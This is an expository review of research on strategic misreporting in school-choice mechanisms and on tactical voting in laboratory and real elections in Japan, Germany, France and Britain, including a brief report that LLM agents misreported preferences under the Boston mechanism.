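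As an invented example, suppose each school has a third of the places, half of the students are naive, and 30% of students value the second school at 0.8 while the rest value it at 0.1. Moving from deferred acceptance to the Boston mechanism lowers expected utility from 0.60 to 0.56 for naive students who value the second school highly, and raises it from 0.37 to 0.41 for other naive students. A naive student who didn't yet know which group they would be in would choose the Boston mechanism, because their expected utility would be 0.46 instead of 0.44.

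These results depend on students ranking the schools alike. In *Playing on a Level Field*, Babaioff, Gonczarowski and Romm (2020) studied large random markets in which students have different preferences and lotteries decide all ties. Their "anything goes" theorems show that substantial shares of both sincere and sophisticated students prefer each mechanism, and that these shares do not shrink to zero as the market grows.

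They also found that some students do better if others know they are sincere. A student known to be sincere will certainly apply to their favourite school, so strategic rivals expect more competition there and may apply elsewhere. In practice, other families don't know who is sincere, so Babaioff and colleagues apply this result to recognisable groups, such as the residents of a neighbourhood. If others' beliefs about a family stayed the same, that family would still do better to be strategic.

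### Estimates from real cities

Since theory allows either result, researchers have tried to measure the gains and losses. *Demand Analysis Using Strategic Reports* (Agarwal and Somaini, 2018) studied applications by 2,128 children entering kindergarten in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between 2004 and 2008. Cambridge used a version of the Boston mechanism and let families list up to three programmes.

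The first test of whether families were strategic used a priority rule. Children had priority at the two schools closest to home, so families living at almost the same distance from a school could have different priorities there. The chance that a family listed a school first fell by about 6 percentage points where the priority ended. At competitive schools it fell by about 7 points, while at uncompetitive ones the drop was too small to distinguish from chance. Preferences should not change suddenly at such a boundary, so the drop is good evidence that some families were responding to the rule.

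The researchers then treated each list as a gamble and estimated which preferences would make that list the family's best choice. They measured utility in miles of travel. On these estimates, 83% of students got the school they listed first, but only 72% got their true favourite. A quarter of students liked the Graham & Parks school best, but only about one in seven listed it first.

Finally, they simulated deferred acceptance with the estimated preferences. The verdict depended on what they assumed about families' beliefs.

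| Assumption about families | Average advantage of Cambridge's rule over deferred acceptance |
|---|---|
| They know their chances and choose the best list | 0.078 miles |
| They overlook how chances differ between groups of students | 0.035 miles |
| They rely on the previous year's chances | 0.032 miles |
| They list their true preferences | −0.065 miles |

All of these effects are small. The largest is equivalent to living about 0.08 miles closer to school, and the estimate based on the previous year's chances is so uncertain that the true advantage could be zero. With accurate beliefs, students who paid full price for school lunches gained the equivalent of about 0.11 miles on average, while those from poorer families, who qualified for free or cheaper lunches, gained about 0.02 miles.

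Mistaken beliefs reduce the benefit because a family has to weigh how much it wants a school against its chance of getting in. A family that overestimates its chance may lose both the popular school and a safer one it could have had, while a family that underestimates it may give up a school it would have gotten into. Under deferred acceptance, neither mistake matters as long as the family ranks schools honestly.

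Agarwal and Somaini also estimated a model in which some families were naive and the rest were strategic with accurate beliefs. By their estimate, about a third were naive. The average naive student still preferred Cambridge's rule, because strategic families left more room at the most popular schools. This fits the prediction of Abdulkadiroğlu, Che and Yasuda, though Agarwal and Somaini assumed that naive and strategic families have the same preferences.

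Caterina Calsamiglia, Chao Fu and Maia Güell also modelled a mixture of honest and strategic families, using data from elementary schools in Barcelona. Babaioff and colleagues report that the Barcelona results resemble those from Cambridge, where both kinds of family gained from the Boston mechanism and strategic families gained more.

Research on New Haven, Connecticut, points the other way. Adam Kapor, Christopher Neilson and Seth Zimmerman found that families misjudged their chances of admission and that these mistakes affected their choices. *Best Response Dynamics in the Boston Mechanism* (Çelebi, 2024) reports that they estimated welfare would rise if the city either switched to deferred acceptance or helped families judge their chances more accurately.

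Monique de Haan and co-authors found that students in Amsterdam would be better off on average under deferred acceptance. Yinghua He studied middle schools in a Beijing neighbourhood and found that honest families gained relative to strategic ones, and that parents played safe too often. The Beijing result fits poorly with the theory that skilful families exploit naive ones, because a family that strategizes badly can do worse than if it had been honest.

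Strategic reporting therefore looks best in studies that assume families have accurate beliefs, and its advantage shrinks or disappears when researchers allow for mistakes. These estimates don't establish how large the effect is elsewhere, because they depend on assumptions about how families would behave under a different rule.

### Do families find a good equilibrium?

The theoretical benefits of the Boston mechanism also depend on families finding the right misreports. *Boston versus deferred acceptance in an interim setting* (Featherstone and Niederle, 2016) tested this in the laboratory. Even in simple settings, with plenty of practice and feedback, people did not reach equilibria that required misreporting. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) summarises the experiment as showing that many people avoided honest lists under the Boston mechanism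 but failed to find the best alternative. Most were honest under deferred acceptance.

In Çelebi's model, the same students apply each year, and each ranks first the best school they seem able to get into, based on the previous year's admission scores. If everyone ranks schools honestly in the first year, the Boston mechanism eventually produces the same assignment as deferred acceptance.

For example, Ana, Ben and Cleo all list X first in the first year, and Ana gets it. In the second year, Ben and Cleo see that they can't get X and list Y first, and Ben gets it. In the third, Cleo lists Z first. Each year reproduces one round of deferred acceptance, so families need several years to reach a result that deferred acceptance would have given them in the first year. If some students always rank schools honestly, the process instead leads to the equilibrium in which they lose their priority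 to strategic students.

Pessimism can prevent a good result. Suppose one student prefers school X and another prefers school Y, but each has priority at the other's favourite. If both play safe by ranking the school where they have priority first, each gets their second choice. Neither can do better by changing their list alone, because the other has priority at the school they want. Deferred acceptance would have given both their favourite. Çelebi shows that pessimistic students may also cycle through assignments that are all worse than the one deferred acceptance would produce.

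The losses can be very large in theory. Ortega (2025), in *A Note on the Strategic Vulnerability of the Boston Mechanism*, studied random markets with equal numbers of students and schools, one place at each school, and unrelated student preferences. With 1,000 students, the average student gets roughly their 7th choice if everyone reports honestly, but roughly their 145th in one equilibrium. In the best equilibrium, the average is close to that under honest reporting.

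Misreporting also removes the mechanism's most attractive feature, the large share of students who get their first choice. When everyone is honest, that share is about 63% in a large market. In every equilibrium, it falls towards zero as the market grows.

The contrast with deferred acceptance is weaker, because the share of families who get their first choice also falls towards zero under that mechanism in these markets. Deferred acceptance produces the same outcome as the best equilibrium of the Boston mechanism, so strategic play does worse only if families reach one of the other equilibria. Even with honest reports, average placement under the Boston mechanism worsens with market size at the same rate as under deferred acceptance, according to *Asymptotic Equivalence of Immediate and Deferred Acceptance* (2026).

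Ortega reaches such a different conclusion from Abdulkadiroğlu, Che and Yasuda partly because their models make opposite assumptions. In Ortega's model, students want different schools, priorities are strict, and everyone has complete information. Misreports then give no useful information about how strongly students prefer a school, and students can get stuck in places they would like to exchange. In Abdulkadiroğlu, Che and Yasuda's model, students want the same schools and only a lottery separates them, so they have little to gain from exchanging places unless some care more than others about which school they get.

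Hoshino and colleagues tested what happens when AI agents choose for people. They gave GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash the preferences and priorities of all five applicants competing for five places, and ran each setting 100 times. Under deferred acceptance, the agents almost always reported the preferences truthfully in most settings. In two settings that an earlier study had used with people, the agents were truthful 95% of the time on average, compared with about 55% for people.

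Under the Boston mechanism, the agents misreported much more often, and those that did tended to get a better match than if everyone had been honest, some of them at others' expense. The experiment shows how well agents can exploit the rule with full information, which is far more than most parents have. If only some families had help from such agents, the inequality that worried Boston's officials could grow.

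### What would settle the dispute

A change of procedure in some places but not others would provide better evidence than simulations. When England banned the Boston mechanism nationally in 2008, 16 local authorities used it and 49 already used deferred acceptance. *From Immediate Acceptance to Deferred Acceptance*, by Terrier, Pathak and Ren, compares how admissions and achievement changed in the two groups, which helps separate the effect of the ban from national trends.

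School records can't show whether families got what they wanted, because families may not rank schools honestly under the Boston mechanism. Researchers would also need confidential surveys, before and after a change of mechanism, in which families rated every school and estimated their chances of getting in. They could then tell which families had misreported, which had judged their chances correctly, and how much each gained or lost.

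If Abdulkadiroğlu, Che and Yasuda are right, the Boston mechanism should do best where families want the same schools and lotteries decide most admissions. If the harm Pathak and Sönmez describe matters more, honest families should lose most where priorities are strict and other families know what they are.

A second test would be to randomly choose some districts that use the Boston mechanism and give all families there accurate information about their chances of admission. If welfare rose above what deferred acceptance would provide, the main problem would be poor information. If honest families still lost places to strategic ones, better information would not be enough.

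Researchers should also record how much time families spend deciding which schools to list. Agarwal and Somaini's estimates leave out this effort, which could easily outweigh a benefit equivalent to 130 metres of travel.

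## What people do in laboratory elections

In a laboratory election, researchers pay voters according to who wins, so they know what the voters want, which they can't learn from school records or real ballots. If a voter earns $1.60 if Orange wins, $1.20 if Green wins and 30 cents if Blue wins, researchers know how she ranks the candidates and how strong her preferences are. They can then count every misreport and calculate what the group gained or lost.

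Experimenters can also change the voting rule and nothing else. Bouton, Gallego and colleagues (2019) point out in *Runoff Elections in the Laboratory* that comparisons between countries can't isolate the rule's effect, because countries choose their own rules, parties adapt to them, and cultures differ.

### A divided majority

Many of these experiments use a problem that Borda described in 1770. A majority splits its support between two similar options, while a minority backs a third option that the majority likes least. If everyone votes honestly under plurality, the minority's option can win even though it is the Condorcet loser. The seven-voter election between a, b and c has this form.

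Forsythe and colleagues used this problem to compare plurality and approval voting with the Borda count. Each group voted eight times in a row, with voters paid as shown below.

| Voters | If Orange wins | If Green wins | If Blue wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $1.60 | $1.20 | $0.30 |
| 4 | $1.20 | $1.60 | $0.30 |
| 6 | $0.60 | $0.60 | $1.90 |

If everyone voted honestly under plurality, Blue would win every election, with six votes to four each for Orange and Green. Blue won only about a quarter of the plurality elections, because Orange's and Green's supporters cast about 37% of their votes for their second choice. Under approval voting, Blue won 19% of elections without polls and 15% with them, between its shares under plurality and the Borda count. These differences are suggestive but not conclusive, because a gap as large as the one between plurality and the other two rules would appear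 about 6% of the time even if the rules made no difference.

Voters in the plurality elections followed the polls, which helps to answer a question that the models of iterative voting left open. From honest ballots, no single voter could have stopped Blue, so people who switch only when their own vote changes the winner would never have moved. In 44 of the 48 polls before plurality elections, one of Orange and Green led the other, and the leader of the two then won or tied for first in all but three elections. Orange and Green were level in the other four polls, and Blue won three of the elections that followed and tied for first in the fourth. Models of poll-following voters predict this pattern.

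Misreporting improved the results a great deal by the Condorcet standard, but only slightly in money. The whole group earned a total of $14.80 when Orange or Green won and $13.80 when Blue won. Without polls, strategic voting therefore raised the average total from $13.80 to about $14.54. Most of the majority's gain came at the expense of Blue's six supporters, who each earned $1.30 less when Blue lost.

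In one group, several of those six fought back by voting for whichever of Orange and Green was trailing. This encouraged that candidate's real supporters to vote for their favourite again, and Blue tied for first in the next two elections. Two other groups found a fairer arrangement, in which the majority took turns electing Orange and Green.

Voters can use past election results, as well as polls, to coordinate. *An Experiment on Coordination in Multi-Candidate Elections* (Forsythe, Myerson and colleagues, 1993) found that under plurality, the Condorcet loser often won when voters had neither polls nor a shared history, and less often when they had either.

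### False answers to pollsters

The same experiment tests Satterthwaite's objection about hidden preferences, because people's poll answers can be compared with their votes. In the Borda elections with polls, Blue's supporters voted honestly 95% of the time but gave honest poll answers only 28% of the time. Most of the rest refused to answer. Hiding their support could help Blue, because supporters of Orange and Green would feel safe burying each other's candidate if Blue looked weak. Orange's and Green's supporters voted honestly 76% of the time and answered polls honestly 32% of the time. They had a reason to make Blue look strong, since that might frighten the other camp into voting honestly.

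There is little sign that the tactic worked. Blue came last in 26 of the 48 Borda polls but won or tied for first in only four of the elections that followed. Forsythe and colleagues thought the other voters recognized the tactic and ignored the polls.

False poll answers were more useful under plurality. Honest answers would have left Orange and Green tied at four each, so the poll wouldn't have shown their supporters which one to back. But 31% of those supporters' answers named their second choice, which helped put one of the two ahead. A misleading poll answer can therefore be an offer to compromise rather than an attempt to deceive.

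### When voters don't know what others want

Even when a majority defeats the Condorcet loser, it can unite behind the wrong alternative. *The Problem of the Divided Majority* (Granic, 2016) tested this by adding a compromise option. The experiment put 336 people into groups of seven and paid each person 100, 80, 60 or 40 units, depending on where the winner stood in their ranking.

| Voters | First (100) | Second (80) | Third (60) | Fourth (40) |
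|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A | D | C | B |
| 3 | B | D | C | A |
| 2 | C | D | A | B |

Option D is nobody's favourite, but it is the Condorcet winner and pays the group the most in total. Option B is the Condorcet loser. Some groups knew this whole table, while people in other groups knew only their own payments and the results of earlier elections. The payoff columns below run from 0, for the option that paid the group least, to 1, for D.

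| Rule | What people knew | D won | B won | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Everyone's preferences | 54% | 35% | 0.63 |
| Plurality | Only their own | 9% | 47% | 0.36 |
| Approval voting | Everyone's preferences | 75% | 17% | 0.84 |
| Approval voting | Only their own | 62% | 24% | 0.73 |
| Borda count | Everyone's preferences | 73% | 7% | 0.83 |
| Borda count | Only their own | 72% | 9% | 0.83 |

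If everyone voted honestly, plurality would always elect B, which is worth about 0.17, so misreporting raised the group's payoff, and raised it most when people knew each other's preferences. The Borda count with honest voting would always elect D, which is worth 1, so misreporting lowered the payoff there, even though people had the same incentives. Groups using the Borda count still earned more than plurality groups.

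The gap narrowed as voters gained experience. By the last election, informed plurality groups elected D 75% of the time, close to the 79% under approval voting and 85% under the Borda count. Uninformed plurality groups also learned to defeat B, but usually by uniting behind A or C. They rarely discovered D because almost nobody voted for it at the start, so the published results did not show that everyone found it acceptable. As a result, the minority's average payment fell from 82.6 units to 75.0, while the majority's hardly changed.

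Voters under the Borda count misreported their preferences more than half the time, yet D, an option that most people liked nearly as much as their favourite, kept winning. Some voters ranked D lower than they really placed it to help their favourite, and others ranked it first to stop an option they disliked. More than half of the participants did both at different times. Granic concluded that these tactics cancelled out, as Lehtinen's counterbalancing argument predicts for an option like D. But the experiment was designed to include such an option, as were Lehtinen's most favourable simulations.

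Since changing a country's voting rule is difficult, Granic suggests keeping plurality for the election and using approval voting or the Borda count for the polls before it. These polls could reveal an option like D in time for voters to unite behind it. The false answers in the earlier Borda polls call for caution, although people might have less reason to answer falsely if the election itself used plurality.

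### Voters who share a goal

Sometimes a majority is divided because its members disagree about the facts. Bouton, Castanheira and Llorente-Saguer (2012), in *Divided Majority and Information Aggregation*, studied this with groups of 12. A computer secretly chose a red or a blue jar and showed each person one ball drawn from it. In the main version, the ball matched the jar's colour two-thirds of the time. The group then voted for red, blue or gray, and the computer always cast seven or nine additional votes for gray. Everyone earned 200 euro cents if the winner matched the jar, 110 if the other jar's colour won, and 20 if gray won.

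With nine votes against it, the group needed ten of its 12 votes on one colour to be sure of beating gray. If everyone voted for the colour of their own ball, gray would usually win and the expected payoff would be 70 cents. If everyone ignored their ball and voted for one agreed colour, they would be right half the time and earn 155 cents on average. Honest voting therefore paid 85 cents less on average, even though everyone in the group wanted the same thing.

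Even so, 94% of people voted honestly in the first round, for the colour of the ball they had seen. Each of the six groups eventually united behind one colour, but it took between 21 and 83 rounds for that colour to start winning every time. They were slow because each person's interest conflicted with the group's. A voter who has seen a red ball does best to vote red as long as most of the others vote honestly, but the group benefits only if many people stop voting honestly at once. Average payoffs rose from 101 cents in the first 50 rounds to 148 in the last 50.

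People stopped voting honestly only when honesty earned them much less than uniting. When the computer cast only seven votes for gray, honest voting was worth about 153 cents, nearly as much as uniting, and all six groups stayed largely honest, with 91% of votes matching the ball.

Approval voting let people support both red and blue, so they could block gray while still using some of their information. Against nine gray votes, groups using it earned 169 cents in the second half of the experiment, compared with 148 under plurality. Against seven, they earned 184, compared with about 139.

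People made fewer mistakes with the approval ballot than with the plurality ballot, even though it offers more choices. Bouton and colleagues counted a vote as a mistake if it wasn't a best response to the equilibrium being played. In the second half, mistakes made up 4% to 5% of approval ballots and 9% to 11% of plurality ballots. Voters had to guess which colour everyone else would settle on under plurality, but they could do well under approval voting without agreeing on one.

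### Rules that are hard to think through

The number of options on a ballot matters less than how hard it is to work out the best vote. *Voting systems and strategic manipulation* (Bassi 2015) compared plurality, approval voting and the Borda count using a theory of how many steps ahead people reason. Participants chose their best response most often under plurality and least often under the Borda count. The same was true of honest votes, since an honest vote is often the best response. A misreport may be either a clever move or a poor guess.

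Van der Straeten and colleagues (2010), in *Strategic, sincere, and heuristic voting under four election rules*, found a similar limit to people's reasoning. Their voters had single-peaked preferences. The theory of rational strategic voting predicted their choices very well under plurality and approval voting, but poorly in two-round elections, where people relied on simple rules of thumb. One such rule, as Granic describes it, is to guess which two candidates have the best chance and vote for the better one. Under the single transferable vote, which works like instant-runoff voting when there is one winner, people voted honestly.

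Voters can also follow a rule of thumb that leads them to compromise when honesty would be better. In the runoff experiment by Bouton and colleagues, groups of 12 voted 60 times. If no candidate won more than half the votes, a computer ran a second round between the top two, using chances that everyone knew. In each election, every voter had a 34% chance of preferring A, 22% of preferring B and 44% of preferring C. Supporters of A and B liked C least.

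Political scientists have long expected runoffs to encourage honest voting in the first round, because a voter's favourite candidate only needs to reach the second. The experiment supports this only weakly at best. Supporters of B voted for B 40% of the time under the runoff rule and 24% under plurality. When B had fewer supporters, the figures were 29% and 28%.

The version with more B supporters had an honest equilibrium. A B supporter did best by voting for B if at least 58% of the other B supporters did the same. In the first election, 67% of B's supporters in the runoff groups voted honestly, but honesty then declined in most groups, and they did not reach that equilibrium. C won about a third of the time under either rule. If everyone had been honest under the runoff rule, C would have won 37% of the time, but B would have won 13% instead of about 2%. Compromising thus kept C out slightly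 more often, but it also meant that B almost never won, even when B had more supporters than A.

Some people kept compromising in extra sessions where C had almost no chance of winning a second round. Bouton and colleagues suspect that these voters misunderstood what their vote could do, perhaps thinking that uniting behind A would stop C from winning outright in the first round. But if seven of the 12 voters support C, C wins however the other five vote.

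Other people never compromised: in the later plurality elections, 15% of participants voted for B every time they preferred B, while 45% never voted for B when they preferred it. Attitudes to risk didn't explain the difference. Tal, Meir and Gal found a similar mix in *A Study of Human Behavior in Online Voting*, which varied the number of voters and their preferences across hundreds of games. They identified at least three groups of people, two of which did not act strategically. The third and largest group usually misreported when this would clearly improve their immediate payoff, and otherwise chose the obvious default.

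In Kube and Puppe's committee experiments, members manipulated the Borda count much more often when they could see the other votes. In school choice experiments, people who ranked schools dishonestly often failed to find a list that served them better than the honest one. People seem willing to misreport for gain, but many do it only when the gain is easy to see. Making a rule harder to exploit won't necessarily make people report honestly, since they may instead act out of caution or follow a habit they learned under a simpler rule.

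### From the laboratory to real electorates

In groups of seven to 14, two or three people can often change the winner, and each can see the effect of their vote. Larger groups don't necessarily behave very differently. *Voting for Compromises* describes three experiments with 5,820 people in small, medium and large electorates. Plurality and rank-order systems could lead groups to choose selfish options, while approval voting and the Borda count favoured fair and efficient ones. This agrees with the small-group finding that plurality can miss a widely acceptable compromise.

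The payments may be a more serious limit. They make preferences measurable by replacing loyalty, anger and principle with a few dollars. A participant who earns $1.60 if Orange wins and $1.20 if Green wins gives up 40 cents by compromising on Green. Real voters may find it harder to abandon a party they believe in or have spent years campaigning for. Experimenters also use the payments to set how much each participant cares about each option, so these experiments can't show whether real voters face options like D.

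Laboratory groups also get unusual amounts of practice, with the same people facing the same choice eight, 60 or 100 times. Even the fastest of the groups with coloured jars would have needed about 80 years to settle on a colour if it had voted once every four years. But real voters have parties, newspapers and campaigners to tell them which candidates can win, while most laboratory participants had to work that out from a few numbers on a board or screen.

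## How common tactical voting is and how often it changes results

Outside the laboratory, strategic voters are hard to count because many of them vote as an honest person would. A voter who would abandon a hopeless favourite has no reason to do so if that favourite is one of the two leading candidates. In *Inferring Strategic Voting*, Kawai and Watanabe (2013) therefore distinguish strategic voters from misaligned votes. Strategic voters choose the vote that would do the most good if it decided the election. A misaligned vote is a vote under plurality for someone other than the voter's favourite.

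Suppose 70% of every candidate's supporters are strategic. If 5% of voters like a hopeless third candidate best, about 3.5% of all votes will be misaligned, meaning cast for someone other than the voter's favorite. If 20% like that candidate best, the figure will be 14%. People are equally strategic in both elections, but a survey that compares preferences with votes would find four times as much tactical voting in the second.

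Most surveys compare people's stated preferences with their reported votes. In *Expressive Voting and Its Cost*, Pons and Tricaud (2017) report that the share of misaligned votes in such surveys ranges from 3% to 17%. They explain that these figures may be too high or too low, because some people falsely claim to have voted for the winner, which makes them look tactical, while others adjust their stated preference to match their vote, which makes them look sincere. Even a truly misaligned vote may not be strategic. Meffert and colleagues (2011) found that other factors explained most of the insincere votes they studied.

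### Similar towns in different races

Kawai and Watanabe used municipal vote totals from Japan's 2005 general election instead of surveys, so they had no data on how individuals voted. They studied districts that each elected one member by plurality.

The researchers first estimated what people wanted by comparing municipalities within a district. Voters in the same district choose between the same candidates and hear the same news about who can win, so differences in the vote between municipalities should partly reflect differences in age, income and education. The researchers also assumed that nobody votes for the candidate they like least, since that can never help.

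They then compared similar municipalities in different districts. For example, one liberal town might be in a liberal district and another in a conservative district, with a liberal, a centrist and a conservative running in each district. If everyone votes honestly, the two towns should vote alike. If the liberal has no chance in the conservative district, strategic voters there will switch to the centrist. The more the votes of such towns differ, the more strategic voters there must be.

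Kawai and Watanabe estimated that 63.4% to 84.9% of voters were strategic, but that only 1.4% to 4.2% voted for someone other than their favourite. The estimates are ranges because nobody can observe what voters believed about the race.

Even so few votes could change many results. In an earlier version of the paper, Kawai and Watanabe (2010) put misaligned votes slightly higher, at 2.4% to 5.5%. They also estimated who would have won the 175 districts they studied if everyone had voted honestly.

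| Party | Seats won | Seats under honest voting |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal Democratic Party | 131 | 86 to 111 |
| Democratic Party of Japan | 35 | 52 to 75 |
| Others | 9 | 11 to 18 |

The effect was large because many districts were close. Whether majorities benefited is less clear. The paper estimates that the Communists were much closer to the Democrats than to the Liberal Democrats. If a Democrat led the honest count against a Liberal Democrat and a Communist, most of the Communist's supporters would presumably have preferred the Democrat to the Liberal Democrat. Tactical votes that made the Democrat lose such a seat would have defeated the majority's choice. Either many voters misjudged who could win, or the model counts some votes as tactical when they had other causes.

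### Two votes on one German ballot

German voters cast two votes at once, which allows a more direct comparison. One is for a party and largely determines each party's share of seats in parliament, so most people have good reason to cast it honestly. The other is for a local candidate, and the candidate with the most votes wins the district.

*On the Extent of Strategic Voting* (Spenkuch 2013) compared party votes and candidate votes across precincts in the 2005 and 2009 elections. If everyone voted honestly, a party with ten points more of the party vote in one precinct than in another should also have about ten points more of the candidate vote there. This was roughly true for candidates who could win. For hopeless candidates the increase was only about 6.5 points, which implies that about 35% of their supporters voted for someone else. Spenkuch tried more than 25 other ways of deciding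 which candidates were hopeless, and the estimates stayed between 28% and 41%.

Several details suggest that these voters were being strategic. They deserted more often when a party they could accept was still in contention, and more often in 2005, when the stakes seemed unusually high. Candidates in second place kept their supporters even when they were far behind, so voters were not simply joining the winning side. But Spenkuch later concluded in *Expressive vs. strategic voters* (2018) that voters don't divide neatly into strategic and sincere types. The 35% is therefore better read as the rate at which people desert in this situation than as a fixed share of voters who are strategic. German voters also have less reason to be tactical than Japanese voters, since the party vote largely settles the balance of power.

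Spenkuch estimated that strategic voting changed the winner in about one in ten German districts, but most of these changes cancelled out nationally. If Germany had filled parliament only from its districts in 2009, strategic voting would have moved the five main parties' seat shares by an average of 2.4 percentage points.

The German results also suggest that people learn to vote tactically. In December 1990, two months after reunification, East Germans were almost 16 points less likely to vote strategically than West Germans, who had decades of practice with the system. By 2005 the gap had disappeared. Spenkuch also estimated, imprecisely, that the share of strategic voters was 24 points lower among people under 30. Both findings fit Satterthwaite's worry that some voters are more skilled at tactical voting than others.

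The evidence on income is mixed. Andrew Eggers and Nick Vivyan found that older and richer voters were more strategic in recent British elections, while education made little difference. Spenkuch found less strategic voting in richer German municipalities, but that comparison is between places, whose richer residents may behave differently from their neighbours.

### When French voters stay loyal

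In French parliamentary and local elections, the top two candidates in the first round go through to a second round a week later. A third joins them if they won the votes of more than 12.5% of registered citizens. Pons and Tricaud compared races where the third candidate just reached this threshold with races where the third candidate just missed it. The two groups should otherwise be similar, so differences in the second round show the effect of the extra candidate.

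*Expressive voting and its consequences*, a summary from the French research institute IPP, reports that the presence of a third candidate in the second round reduced the top two candidates' combined vote by 6.9 percentage points. Some of the third candidate's voters would otherwise have abstained or spoiled their ballots, but between 45% and 73% would have voted for one of the top two. People stayed loyal even when the first round, a week earlier, had shown that their candidate had little chance.

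Voters who stayed loyal to a third candidate often helped elect the candidate they liked least. Pons and Tricaud looked at races where the third candidate was to the left or to the right of both rivals and was unlikely to finish in the top two. In 19.2% of these races, the third candidate's presence caused the defeat of whichever of the top two was politically closer. The defeated candidate was the Condorcet winner, because they would have beaten the other leading candidate with the support of the third candidate's voters, and the third candidate with the support of the other leader's voters.

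In about a fifth of these contests, more compromising would have given a majority a result it preferred. Voters' failure to compromise also let Blue win about a quarter of the laboratory elections under plurality. The French figure doesn't apply to every French election, since many have no third candidate in the second round. But it is unusually good evidence about whether compromising makes results better or worse, because the researchers did not have to infer voters' preferences from survey answers.

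### Votes and seats in Britain

People often assume that tactical voting in Britain hurts the Liberal Democrats, who are usually the third party. Herrmann, Munzert and Selb (2016), in *Determining the effect of strategic voting on election results*, tested this for the 1997 and 2001 elections. They compared the actual votes with estimates of how many people in each constituency preferred each party. They used a statistical model to make these estimates because national surveys had only a handful of respondents in each constituency.

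*The conventional wisdom about tactical voting is wrong* (2015) puts the share of tactical voters at 5% to 10%. The rate was similar in both elections studied, but tactical votes changed the winner in many more seats in 1997. The researchers explain on an LSE blog that most tactical votes in England's 528 constituencies went from the Liberal Democrats to the other two parties, yet the Liberal Democrats gained the most seats from tactical voting. A party loses no seats when supporters leave it where it was going to lose anyway, and it may need only a few hundred extra votes to win where it is a close second.

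Estimates of tactical voting in the 2024 election vary widely. The Electoral Reform Society's *A System out of Step* (2024) reports that one in three voters said they had voted tactically. Best for Britain's *2024 General Election Report* estimates that 91 Labour and Liberal Democrat MPs in England and Wales owed their seats to tactical votes. Both organisations are campaign groups, and Best for Britain ran a tactical-voting website during the election. Election Analysis' *Tactical voting* concludes that tactical voting affected relatively few constituencies.

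The British Election Study, which interviews the same people repeatedly, provides better evidence of who switched and where. *The Liberal Democrats in 2024* (Griffiths, Green and Fieldhouse, 2024) found that 44% of people who had voted Labour in 2019 switched to the Liberal Democrats in seats where that party was the Conservatives' main rival. Far fewer did so in other seats. Some of the 44% may have come to like the Liberal Democrats more, but that would not explain why switching depended so much on the local race.

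To account for changing tastes, Miori and Green's *The Most Disproportionate UK Election* uses the party each person liked best during the campaign. Labour and Liberal Democrat supporters often voted for each other's party when they thought it was in a close race with the Conservatives. Conservative supporters and supporters of Reform UK, a newer party to the Conservatives' right, rarely did the same for each other. Yet 72% of people who liked Reform best ranked the Conservatives second, and 52% of those who liked the Conservatives best ranked Reform second. Labour won 411 seats with 33.7% of the national vote, and in many of those seats the Conservatives and Reform together had more votes than Labour.

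This does not mean that a majority in those places preferred the Conservatives to Labour, because that also depends on which of the two the smaller parties' supporters preferred. Two invented constituencies show how.

| | Labour | Conservative | Reform | Liberal Democrat and Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First constituency | 35 | 33 | 22 | 10 |
| Second constituency | 35 | 33 | 15 | 17 |

Suppose that in a contest between only the Conservative and Labour candidates, 72% of Reform's supporters would vote Conservative, 6% would vote Labour and the rest would abstain, while all Liberal Democrat and Green supporters would vote Labour. The Conservative would win the first constituency by about 49 to 46, and Labour would win the second by about 53 to 44. Under plurality, Labour wins both. Right-wing voters lost the first seat by failing to compromise, but they would have lost the second in any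 fair contest with Labour.

### Other voting rules

Supporters of instant-runoff voting say it lets people vote honestly, because a vote for a hopeless favourite passes to the voter's next choice. In Green-Armytage's simulations, groups could seldom change its result by compromising. Andrew Eggers and Tobias Nowacki, writing on the *Journal of Politics* blog, measured how much an individual voter could expect to gain by voting tactically. They used the preferences of about 220,000 people in 160 election surveys and assumed that voters were uncertain about the result.

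When voters could predict the result fairly well and few others were strategic, the average gain from strategy was about five times higher under plurality than under instant-runoff voting. The gap grew when voters were less certain and more of the others were strategic. But when voters had precise information and everyone else was honest, more of them could gain by misreporting under instant-runoff voting than under plurality, though they gained less.

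A hypothetical election suggests why other people's strategy matters. Of 100 voters, 40 like C best, 31 rank the candidates A, B, C, and 29 like B best. Of B's supporters, 15 prefer A to C and 14 prefer C to A. Under instant-runoff voting, honest ballots eliminate B, and C then beats A by 54 to 46. If two of A's supporters rank B first, A is eliminated instead and B beats C by 60 to 40. Once those two have switched, the other 29 have nothing to gain by joining them. Under plurality voting, B would need 12 of A's supporters to beat C, and each one who switches makes A's chances look worse to the rest.

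Laboratory elections gave only weak support to the idea that runoffs encourage honest voting in the first round. *Is there more strategic voting under plurality or majority runoff?* (*International Political Science Review*, December 2025) tests this idea on presidential elections. Its 2023 conference version used surveys of 74,063 people in 51 elections across 20 countries. Voters abandoned weak candidates at least as often in the first round of a runoff as under plurality. *Voter Beliefs and Strategic Voting in Two-Round Elections*, by Plutowski, Weitz-Shapiro and Winters, similarly found that first-round voters in Brazil's 2018 presidential election moved from weak candidates to strong ones about as often as voters in single-round elections.

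By contrast, evidence from Brazil's mayoral elections suggests that a second round may reduce compromising somewhat, though some voters clearly still vote tactically in the first. Brazilian law assigns cities one round or two according to their population, and the economist Thomas Fujiwara compared cities near the population threshold. Spenkuch reports that voters deserted third-placed candidates more often where there was only one round. Cities of nearly the same size are easier to compare than countries, although Pons and Tricaud note that the rule may also affect who stands.

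### Did majorities get what they preferred?

Tactical votes are most likely to help a majority when they come from supporters of a hopeless candidate who know which two candidates can win. Suppose x has 40 supporters, y has 37, and a third candidate has 23, of whom 18 prefer y to x. If 35% of those 23 desert their candidate, as in Germany, and they are typical of the group, y gains about six votes and x about two. That is just enough to elect y, whom voters prefer to x by 55 to 45.

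Real voters don't always meet these conditions. Miori and Green found that in 2024, 16.5% of respondents thought Labour and the Liberal Democrats were the front-runners in their constituency, when this was true for only 1.3%. Herrmann and colleagues found that some tactical voters in 1997 and 2001 abandoned candidates who could have won. If only one side compromises, it can win seats where most people would have preferred a candidate from the other side.

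The evidence suggests that tactical voting is common enough to change a noticeable minority of local results, and the French runoffs show that majorities can lose when too few people vote tactically. Laiho's account of Eggers and Nowacki's work, in which strategy slightly improved results under plurality, fits this. But the studies of Japan, Germany and Britain mainly count seats where tactical voting changed the winner, and those changes could have helped or hurt the candidate a majority preferred.

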